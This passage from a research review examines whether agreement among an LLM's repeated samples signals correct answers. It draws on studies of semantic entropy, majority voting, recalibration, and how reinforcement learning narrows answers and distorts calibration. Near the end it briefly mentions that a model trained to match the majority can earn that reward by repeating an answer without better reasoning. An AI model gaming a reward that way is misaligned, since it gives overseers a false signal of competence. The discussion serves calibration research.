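*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in medicine, measuring consistency across related prompts instead of repeated samples. More consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjustment for their scores on medical benchmarks. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it. The finding is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it does not help identify individual bad answers.

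### Questions with several defensible answers

A stable answer can also hide other answers that are just as defensible. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested this with number sequences. After 7, 11, 15, the next number is 19 if the rule is to add four, but 15 under another of the rules they allowed. They gave OpenAI's models a list of the possible types of rule, then asked for the next number and for the rule in separate prompts, at a temperature of zero. The number fitted the rule the model gave 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Random choices among the valid answers would have matched only 9% to 15% of the time.

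These percentages measure agreement between two different questions, not agreement across samples. The more relevant test used token probabilities, which were available only for text-davinci-003. Bartsch and colleagues checked whether the model gave the valid next numbers it had not chosen a higher probability than every invalid number, and it almost always did. The same check on the rules succeeded at most 30% of the time.

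They conclude that models usually place significant weight on alternative answers, but the probabilities could be very small. The median log probability was −13.8 for valid numbers that the model didn't choose and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to about one in a million and one in a billion. The valid alternatives were clearly more probable than the invalid numbers, but at the median no realistic number of samples would have revealed them.

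When asked whether their numbers fitted their rules, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 overestimated how often they did, and GPT-4 underestimated it. All three models are now obsolete.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, found a similar problem with ordinary questions and five newer models, including GPT-4.1. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The models almost never asked what a vague question meant. They tended to settle on one interpretation and answer consistently, so the uncertainty scores for these answers were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

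Questions with several valid answers can make a model look uncertain even when every answer is right. For example, it may name a different desert animal each time. Goloburda and colleagues rated how well uncertainty measures rank answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions.

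Tomov and colleagues prove that when several answers may be right, no calculation based only on a model's answer distribution can determine the model's error. If the true distribution is the same as the model's, the error is zero. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under the model, the error is at least log *K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers, because that probability is at most 1/*K*. The model's samples would look the same in both cases.

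Tomov and colleagues' experiments fit the proof. Given two questions, semantic entropy identified the one with the larger error 73% to 91% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 52% to 67% of the time on two datasets whose questions have several valid answers. "Error" here means any departure from a true distribution, which they estimate from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For a question asking for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimate 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that said Elsa every time would have a large error on this measure, despite always being right. The figures therefore overstate the problem for someone who needs just one valid answer.

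### Errors that agreement was never meant to catch

Supporters of semantic entropy can reply that they never expected it to detect self-consistent errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed it to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They treat consistent errors learned from bad training data as a separate problem with a different mechanism. They write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

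Farquhar and colleagues' test questions led to errors of every kind, and semantic entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Three alternatives scored between 0.687 and 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations were a principal category of error. But they tested models such as Llama 2, from 2023, and the trend that Tan and colleagues found suggests that the mix of errors changes as models grow. Semantic entropy detects only inconsistent errors, so it becomes less useful as those errors become rarer.

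The reply also leaves users unable to tell from the samples whether an answer is probably right. Low semantic entropy is good evidence that the answer isn't a confabulation, but its chance of being right depends on how often that model repeats errors on that kind of question.

The three views therefore disagree about how often unanimous answers are right, why samples agree, and what else can detect errors. If nearly all unanimous answers are right on the questions people actually ask, self-consistent errors are rare enough to tolerate, but if many are wrong, agreement is a poor guide to confidence. Agreement deserves more trust when separate lines of reasoning reach the same answer than when a low temperature or training has narrowed the range of answers. If stated confidence, internal activity or a second model can expose errors that more sampling would miss, users have a remedy.

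## How well agreement predicts correctness, and what recalibration can repair

Ding tested the agreement rate on questions that models often get wrong. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI models each of their questions 50 times at a temperature of 1, which produced 265,000 samples. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers. Each participant compared two set-ups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with a request to reason step by step against mini without one, or mini against the full GPT-4.1.

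Ding measured how well agreement tracks correctness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of set-up and question set. These numbers understate the link a little because each answer is simply right or wrong. If half the answers are right, even a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one reaches only about 0.87. The lowest correlation, 0.20 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA), corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, and the highest, 0.59 (mini on AIME), to roughly 0.85. Every set-up had a higher correlation on AIME than on GPQA, which makes sense if wrong answers scatter more on AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers.

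The table gives the GPQA results for four set-ups. The column for answers with less than 80% agreement is calculated from the other figures, so it is approximate.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answers right | Share with at least 80% agreement | Right, at least 80% agreement | Right, less than 80% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% | 0.30 |
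| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but 48% of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. For every model, answers with high agreement were more likely to be correct, but the increase was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (from about 35% to 52%) than for mini with step-by-step reasoning (from about 38% to 72%). Most of GPT-4.1's agreement rates were close to 1, which left little room to rank its answers by agreement.

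In every row, the expected calibration error (ECE) is within 0.01 of the gap between mean agreement and accuracy. This happens only when agreement exceeds accuracy at nearly every level of agreement, and miscalibration in one consistent direction is the easiest kind to correct.

Several participants often ran the same question, so Ding also checked whether confident mistakes recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

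### Option order, routing and Claude

Position bias can also inflate agreement on multiple-choice questions. Ding tested for this on 48 GPQA questions, with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

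Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain this, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling, so such a preference should help about as often as it hurts in any order. The confidence intervals overlap, and chance may account for part of the drop. The changes in the content the models chose are better evidence that some of the agreement depended on the position of the options.

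Ding also simulated a routing scheme in which a cheap model answers first and passes low-agreement questions to a more expensive one. The scheme reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for using mini on every question. But this is weak evidence against agreement as a signal. No signal can make routing worthwhile if the more expensive model is no better at the questions it receives, and GPT-4.1, which received the low-agreement questions, got only 33% right when it answered everything.

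Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answers were no less accurate.

In a smaller check, Ding drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94, and 36% of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding sees the same pattern as with GPT-4.1, where the most consistent model is not the most accurate. However, Opus got only about two fewer questions right than Sonnet (58% compared with 63%), and Ding could not control the temperature. The check does show that high agreement can occur alongside many errors in models other than OpenAI's. When Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 10 times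 out of 14.

The participants in the main study took the same course and may have shared code, so their runs weren't fully independent. Nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 questions with known versions, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) with the same accuracy. The differences in ECE and rank correlation were in the same direction as before but weren't statistically significant.

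Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed the same 6 of the 46 questions they had in common. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all six keys are wrong, that GPT-4.1 answered those questions correctly with high agreement, and that the full set has the same share of wrong keys. GPT-4.1's error rate at high agreement would then fall from 48% to about 31%, which is still far too high to treat 80% agreement as 80% confidence.

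GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models now exist. Ding didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, except perhaps in the Claude check.

### Newer models

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models and the older GPT-4o on 94 quiz cases. Each case had medical images and five possible diagnoses. Each model answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1.

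| Model | Majority answers right | Fleiss' kappa | AUROC, agreement rate | ECE, agreement rate | AUROC, combined score | ECE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.79–0.80 | 0.790 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.73–0.75 | 0.740 | 0.206 | 0.767 | 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.73–0.76 | 0.668 | 0.304 | 0.676 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.77–0.79 | 0.577 | 0.413 | 0.629 | 0.356 |

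GPT-4o was almost as repeatable as Gemini, but its agreement rate barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The kappas alone gave no reason to trust one model's agreement more than the other's. The sample is small, though, so the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC are wide, running from 0.464 to 0.689 for GPT-4o and from 0.682 to 0.897 for Gemini.

The combined score multiplies the agreement rate by the model's average stated confidence in that answer. If an answer appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers the score, which tends to improve an overconfident model's ECE even if the stated confidence is uninformative. The AUROCs are a fairer test, and they rose by only 0.01 to 0.05. Han and colleagues devised the score after they had the data, and they say it needs testing on other cases.

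An entropy-based score had a lower ECE than the agreement rate for all four models, but its AUROCs were within 0.02 of the agreement rate's. So the lower ECE came mostly from a better scale, not from more information about which answers were wrong.

Agreement looks like a much better predictor of correctness on questions that models usually get right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They mostly varied the wording, option order or other details instead of repeating one prompt, so their consistency score is a stricter test than agreement across samples. Of the 20,792 answers that scored at least 0.8, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of the other 2,378.

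A more alarming figure from the same data is that 60% of all the errors had high consistency. The consistent group was almost nine times as large, so it contained most of the errors despite its low error rate. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the mistakes would have remained.

### Reasoning models and lucky guesses

Althoubi's experiment with two Qwen3 models isolates the effect of reasoning because each model uses the same weights with reasoning on or off. The table shows the AUROC of agreement across eight samples per question for MATH-500 (a set of competition maths problems) and for four other sets combined.

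| Model and questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3 8B, other sets | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 32B, other sets | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement ranked answers well in both modes, but slightly less well with reasoning on. The difference didn't hold on every question set, and it disappeared when Althoubi averaged over eight models from several families. Reasoning also made errors rarer. With it on, fewer than half the samples were right on 14% of questions on average, down from 37%.

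The choice of questions mattered more than the mode. Two of the other four sets are multiple-choice, where a model can be right by luck, and no amount of agreement can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this limits AUROC. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right, and suppose the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

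$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The best possible score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, and ranks lucky guesses above wrong answers half the time:

$$\text{highest AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right. With four options, $K$ is 0.18, and more than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is then 0.735, so the model's 0.605 is less poor than it looks.

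On the ultrasound cases, GPT-4o must often have repeated wrong diagnoses instead of guessing among the options. Its AUROC was 0.577, well below the limit of 0.86 that the same formula gives for five options and 47% accuracy.

### When voting lowers accuracy

When a model repeats a wrong answer, majority voting can also lower its chance of being right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

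The two results are consistent because voting exaggerates whatever lead an answer already has. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer and 50% give the same wrong one. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is rarely right. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the right answer's share of the samples, which is less than half if another answer is ahead. Gains can be larger, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

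The 56.6% and 65.7% therefore provide little information about voting beyond the models' accuracy. The majority answer was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and voting hurts on nearly all such questions where the model sometimes gives the right answer. The share of questions on which voting hurts would be much smaller if the questions were easier.

Bahuguna also tried using agreement among eight samples to decide whether to vote over 64. The software accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of the eight matched, and otherwise took the larger vote. Compared with always voting over 64, this used 63% as many samples with Qwen and 71% as many with Llama, and accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. As in Ding's study, using agreement this way saved computation but didn't identify the questions on which the vote was wrong.

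Voting can also fail when agreement is low. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote over five samples, using models with at most a billion parameters. Voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the questions, although it improved overall accuracy in seven of eight tests. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting introduced an error, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Low agreement would have been a useful warning there, unlike in the cases where GPT-4.1 repeated the same wrong option.

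### Recalibrating the agreement rate

Supporters of agreement have a good reply to figures like GPT-4.1's, which is that researchers can recalibrate the agreement rate. If they have some questions with known answers, they can measure how often answers at each level of agreement are correct and report that number instead.

The simplest way to recalibrate is binning. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. Its samples all agree on 120 of the questions, and 78 of those answers are right. The researcher replaces the confidence of 1.00 with 78/120, or 0.65. Of the other 80 answers, 22 are right, so they get a confidence of 0.275, or several values if the researcher divides them further by agreement rate.

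This reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy among the unanimous answers from 0.35 to zero, and improves the Brier score from 0.35 to about 0.23. But the 42 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 78 right ones, so a researcher who needs answers that are at least 90% reliable can't get them from this group with any cut-off. They can check all 120, check a random selection or find another signal.

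With only two confidence values, the AUROC is 0.68 both before and after recalibration, because the order of the answers stays the same.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible version of binning. It assumes only that accuracy shouldn't fall as agreement rises. Where accuracy does fall, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint accuracy, repeating this until no falls remain. The result is a step function that turns each agreement rate into a confidence. Bahuguna's results illustrate this well because accuracy didn't rise steadily with agreement for either model. The table adds the values that isotonic regression would give these groups.

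| Agreement rate | Qwen, right | Qwen, recalibrated | Llama, right | Llama, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 19 of 56 (34%) | 30% | 24 of 79 (30%) | 30% |
| 50% to 75% | 23 of 83 (28%) | 30% | 28 of 84 (33%) | 32% |
| 75% to 100% | 31 of 59 (53%) | 53% | 10 of 35 (29%) | 32% |

After recalibration, Qwen's answers are assigned a 53% chance of being right when agreement is high and 30% when it is lower. Llama's answers all receive almost the same confidence, because its agreement rate barely predicted correctness.

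The same procedure would remove most of GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.41 in Ding's study. More than three quarters of its GPQA answers would then have a confidence of about 52%.

Recalibration can also raise scores that are too low. For example, Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a similarity score that averaged 62% on SQuAD, although the model got 83% of the questions right.

Isotonic regression often works very well on other confidence scores. Yang and colleagues, who studied confidence in a model's success rate across samples, applied it to stated confidence for three models on seven data sets. In one case, the ECE fell from 0.55 to 0.02. Where stated confidence was already well calibrated, there was little to gain, and in one such case the ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.026.

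All of this requires known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that needs none, because it applies isotonic regression to whether sampled answers match. The method guarantees only that the resulting confidence matches the model's self-consistency on average. If the model is right on only 65% of its unanimous answers, a confidence score that accurately predicts unanimity will still be too high.

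### What happens when the questions change

The 0.65 in the example depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. All samples agreed on 78% of the questions the model got right and on 42% of those it got wrong. Suppose both rates stay the same on a new set of questions, but the model's overall accuracy is $a$ instead of 50%. The share of unanimous answers that are right is then

$$\frac{0.78\,a}{0.78\,a + 0.42\,(1-a)}$$

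This gives 0.88 on an easier set with 80% accuracy and 0.38 on a harder set with 25% accuracy. A researcher who kept using 0.65 would be 23 percentage points too low on the first set and 27 too high on the second.

The two rates can change as well. If the new questions involve popular misconceptions, the model may be unanimous on 78% of its wrong answers too. A unanimous answer would then be no more likely to be right than any other. The researcher would see the same number of unanimous right answers as before and would need to check the answers to notice the problem.

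Published results vary about as much as this example. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement were right 52% of the time, while highly consistent answers in the finance study were right 94% of the time. This share can also vary for one model on one benchmark. In Ding's study, it ranged from 57% to 64% for GPT-4.1 mini across three groups of participants, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 72%.

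Two other studies tested what happens when calibration moves to new questions or models, although neither used the agreement rate alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the majority answer by the average confidence the model stated in the samples that gave that answer. This score had an ECE of 17.6% on question sets similar to those used in training and 30.5% on different ones. Extra training to improve calibration lowered these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%. The improvement carried over to the different question sets, but their ECE was still slightly higher than that of the similar sets before the extra training.

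Althoubi fitted a score that combined agreement with five other signals. When fitted and tested on Olmo models, it had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.870. A version fitted on Gemma models ranked the same Olmo answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.837, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.343. Transfer doesn't always worsen calibration, since a version fitted on Qwen models also had an ECE of 0.097 on Olmo.

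Recalibration also depends on how the answers were sampled. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time in the long run, five samples will all give it about 33% of the time, but 20 samples will do so only about 1% of the time. Full agreement among five samples is therefore much weaker evidence than full agreement among 20, and a confidence fitted to one number of samples or one temperature doesn't apply to another.

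Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small labelled sample in each new domain before relying on consistency there. The sample size needed depends on the precision required. If about 65% of unanimous answers are right, checking 25 of them gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, compared with about 9 for 100 answers and about 5 for 400.

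## Why repeated samples agree

High agreement is strong evidence of a right answer in some studies and weak evidence in others, partly because some questions are harder and partly because samples can agree for different reasons. The model may have learned the answer from many sources, or the sampling settings may leave little room for variation. Post-training may have concentrated the probability on one answer, or the model may favour a particular wrong answer. Several of these causes can act on the same question, but changing the temperature, the training or the prompt should affect agreement differently depending on the cause.

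### Answers that the training data supports

Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, give the explanation most favourable to treating agreement as a sign of knowledge. At temperatures above zero, answers well supported by the training data cluster tightly, while guesses scatter. If this were the only cause of agreement, it would be low wherever the model lacked the facts and high, even at a temperature of 1, wherever the model had them.

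The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested come closest to this. When these models answered directly, their agreement was usually well calibrated. The researchers also tested their explanation, which requires a model to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. They gave Qwen2.5 models of several sizes a little extra training to predict this spread from the question alone. The training used only the models' own samples, without reference answers. On grade-school maths problems, the models that learned to predict the spread most accurately also tended to have the best-calibrated agreement.

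However, an answer can be well supported in the training data and still be false. Izzard and colleagues built a database of food ingredients by asking a model for each value many times, and they warn that all the samples share the model's systematic errors. On 30 reference ingredients, the median of the repeated answers still had a typical error of 31.9% for nutrient ratios. Checking that the numbers in each record added up, and searching the web when they didn't, cut this to 10.1%. The software also looked up values on which the samples disagreed, so some of the improvement may have come from those lookups.

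### Settings that leave little room for variation

A low temperature can make samples agree on any question, whether or not the training data supports the answer. If temperature is the cause, changing it should change the agreement but leave the typical answer about the same, as in the earlier example where lowering a model's temperature raised kappa from 0.36 to 1.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay scoring from August 2026, tested this almost directly. Its author, Sunkavalli, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 125 essays three times at temperature zero. (The provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth.)

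Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between a model's repeated scores. The model at 100% gave identical scores in every run at temperature zero. The original plan covered only the six cheapest models. Sunkavalli later added the other five, for which the share was 44% to 61%.

Changing the temperature from 0.7 to zero shifted each model's average score by no more than 9 points. The models differed far more from one another, ranging from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them.

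More repetition wouldn't fix this, because it "sharpens a biased estimate", in Sunkavalli's words. The random variation between repeats had a standard deviation of about 43 points across the models. Averaging three runs reduces that to 25 points, and averaging a hundred to about 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, would still score essays about 189 points below the human reference.

Each Portuguese essay had only one set of human scores, taken from online correction platforms, so the 189 points are not a precise measure of error. A second collection of English essays had two trained raters. Their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

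### Training that rewards one answer

Post-training can narrow the spread of sampled answers, much as lowering the temperature does. But because post-training changes the model's weights, sampling at a temperature of 1 no longer shows the original spread. The clearest case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

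Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If it gives A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when $q = 1$, so the reward favours giving A every time. Under the logarithmic penalty of base-model training, the average penalty is instead

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

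and it is lowest when $q = 0.6$. Base training therefore leads to an agreement rate of 60% and the reward leads to 100%, but A is right 60% of the time in both cases. Single-sample accuracy does improve, from 52% to 60%, because the model stops giving the less likely answer. Training on human preferences can work the same way. If raters usually prefer A, a model that always gives A gets the highest reward unless something restrains it.

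Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when this penalty is weak, training tends to put nearly all the probability on a single valid output. This is much easier to learn than keeping many valid outputs in their original proportions, because the model only has to favour one token at each position.

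The reward doesn't favour one correct solution over another, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out. But the solution that is most likely at the start appears in more of the training samples, so training reinforces it more often. In a simplified model, that solution eventually gets all the probability. The simplified model leaves out the penalty and how learning one solution affects the others.

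*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this narrowing from successful learning, in which probability moves from wrong solutions to right ones. It measures narrowing by the effective number of correct solutions, which is the exponential of their entropy. Four equally likely methods give an effective number of 4. If one method takes 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, the number is about 1.2. Narrowing matters even when a problem has one right final answer, because the argument for majority voting relies on different lines of reasoning reaching the same result. If a model has only one method left, ten matching samples are closer to one solution repeated ten times than to ten independent solutions.

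### Experiments on post-training and calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is a standard reference for the loss of calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to support the point that ordinary reinforcement learning often erodes calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite it to support the point that base models' next-token probabilities are well calibrated.

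Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether agreement between samples was calibrated in three versions of one Mistral model. The first was the base model, the second had extra training on example answers, and the third had further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because training on example answers uses the same kind of penalty as base training. They sampled all three at temperature 1, so a low temperature can't explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

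Damani and colleagues studied stated confidence instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. One version got the ordinary reward for right answers. For the other, they subtracted a Brier penalty, so with $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward was

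$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor does best on average by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.20. In general, stating the true probability $p$ earns an average of $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

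Some proper scoring rules don't work here because they can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an accurate 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The table shows the results on HotPotQA and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
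|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotPotQA, but probably only because accuracy rose. The remaining ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get the same results. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

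The Brier penalty corrected most of the overconfidence on HotPotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that the training steps that improve accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they separate the two objectives. Damani and colleagues' proof describes the best possible end result, so it doesn't rule out such a conflict during training.

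Overconfidence can also come from a detail of the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the chance that disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With GRPO, a popular algorithm, the ECE was 0.292. Leaving out one step of GRPO reduced it to 0.036 and barely changed accuracy (67% and 68%).

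GRPO compares each prediction's reward with the rewards of other predictions for the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. When most predictions are high, the rewards vary most in cases where the effect doesn't occur. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in the cases that should correct it.

### Calibrated confidence with repetitive samples

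A Brier penalty can calibrate a model's stated confidence without making its samples more varied, because the model still earns the highest reward by always giving its most likely answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured both calibration and diversity in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, and on a version of HotPotQA with missing paragraphs. They scored diversity by how many of three samples were distinct, with a maximum score of 1.

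| Questions and reward | ECE, stated confidence | Diversity of samples |
|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, right answers only | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| DDXPlus, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| HotPotQA, right answers only | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| HotPotQA, with Brier penalty | 0.13 | 0.62 |

On the medical cases, stated confidence became almost perfectly calibrated while the samples became more repetitive. Someone who looked only at repeated diagnoses would have seen less uncertainty after the change. Puri and colleagues don't report how diverse single answers were before training, so the table can't show how much reinforcement learning had already reduced that diversity.

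They also trained a model to list three different diagnoses in each response. Ten such responses contained about eight distinct diagnoses on average, compared with about four in 30 single answers from the ordinary model. The lists also included more distinct correct diagnoses. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer.

Another remedy is to reward the model for the probability it gives to the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding the logarithm of this probability gave good success rates and left some probability on every plausible answer. Models trained directly for success concentrated their probability on fewer answers and were more prone to confident mistakes.

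Some training, by contrast, rewards agreement itself. Without labelled answers, a developer can reward each sample for matching the majority. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) warns that a model can earn this reward by learning to repeat an answer without reasoning any better. It proposes excluding the answer tokens from the training signal, so that only the reasoning is reinforced. Pres and colleagues advocate training for consistency across related prompts, but they combine it with a reward or penalty based on known answers, because a model could otherwise be perfectly consistent by giving the same useless answer to everything.

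### A steady preference for one wrong answer

If a model favours a particular wrong answer, independent samples will agree on it because it is the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement this explains. They took a real batch of samples with a wrong majority and simulated other batches by drawing answers independently, at the frequencies found in the model's other batches on the same question. They then compared agreement in the real batch with agreement in the simulated batches that also had a wrong majority.

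Suppose the other batches show that a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and three wrong answers 50%, 15% and 5% of the time. Simulated batches of 50 samples with a wrong majority have an average agreement rate of about 51%. If the real batch has the same rate, fixed preferences explain all of the agreement. If the real rate is 68%, fixed preferences explain only about three quarters of it, and something else must have made those samples cluster.

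The table shows the share of agreement that the simulations reproduced on GPQA, the multiple-choice science questions, and on AIME, the competition maths problems.

| Model | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.915 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.806 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.927 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.004 | 1.041 |
| Four other open-weight models | 1.001–1.011 | 1.013–1.056 |

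Fixed preferences explain most of the agreement in every case, and essentially all of it for the five open-weight models. Some values are slightly above 1 because the preferences were estimated from limited data, which makes the simulated answers a little too concentrated.

For the GPT-4.1 family, a simpler simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly over the alternatives, as the most optimistic case for agreement assumes, reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement. So the models' wrong answers must have concentrated on particular alternatives, which differed from question to question.

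The GPT-4.1 and open-weight samples were collected differently, so any difference in agreement could reflect the model family, the procedure, or both. The GPT-4.1 data come from Ding's study, whose participants wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed procedure for the open-weight models, drawing four batches of 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. These results therefore don't establish that GPT-4.1 has an additional source of agreement that open-weight models lack.

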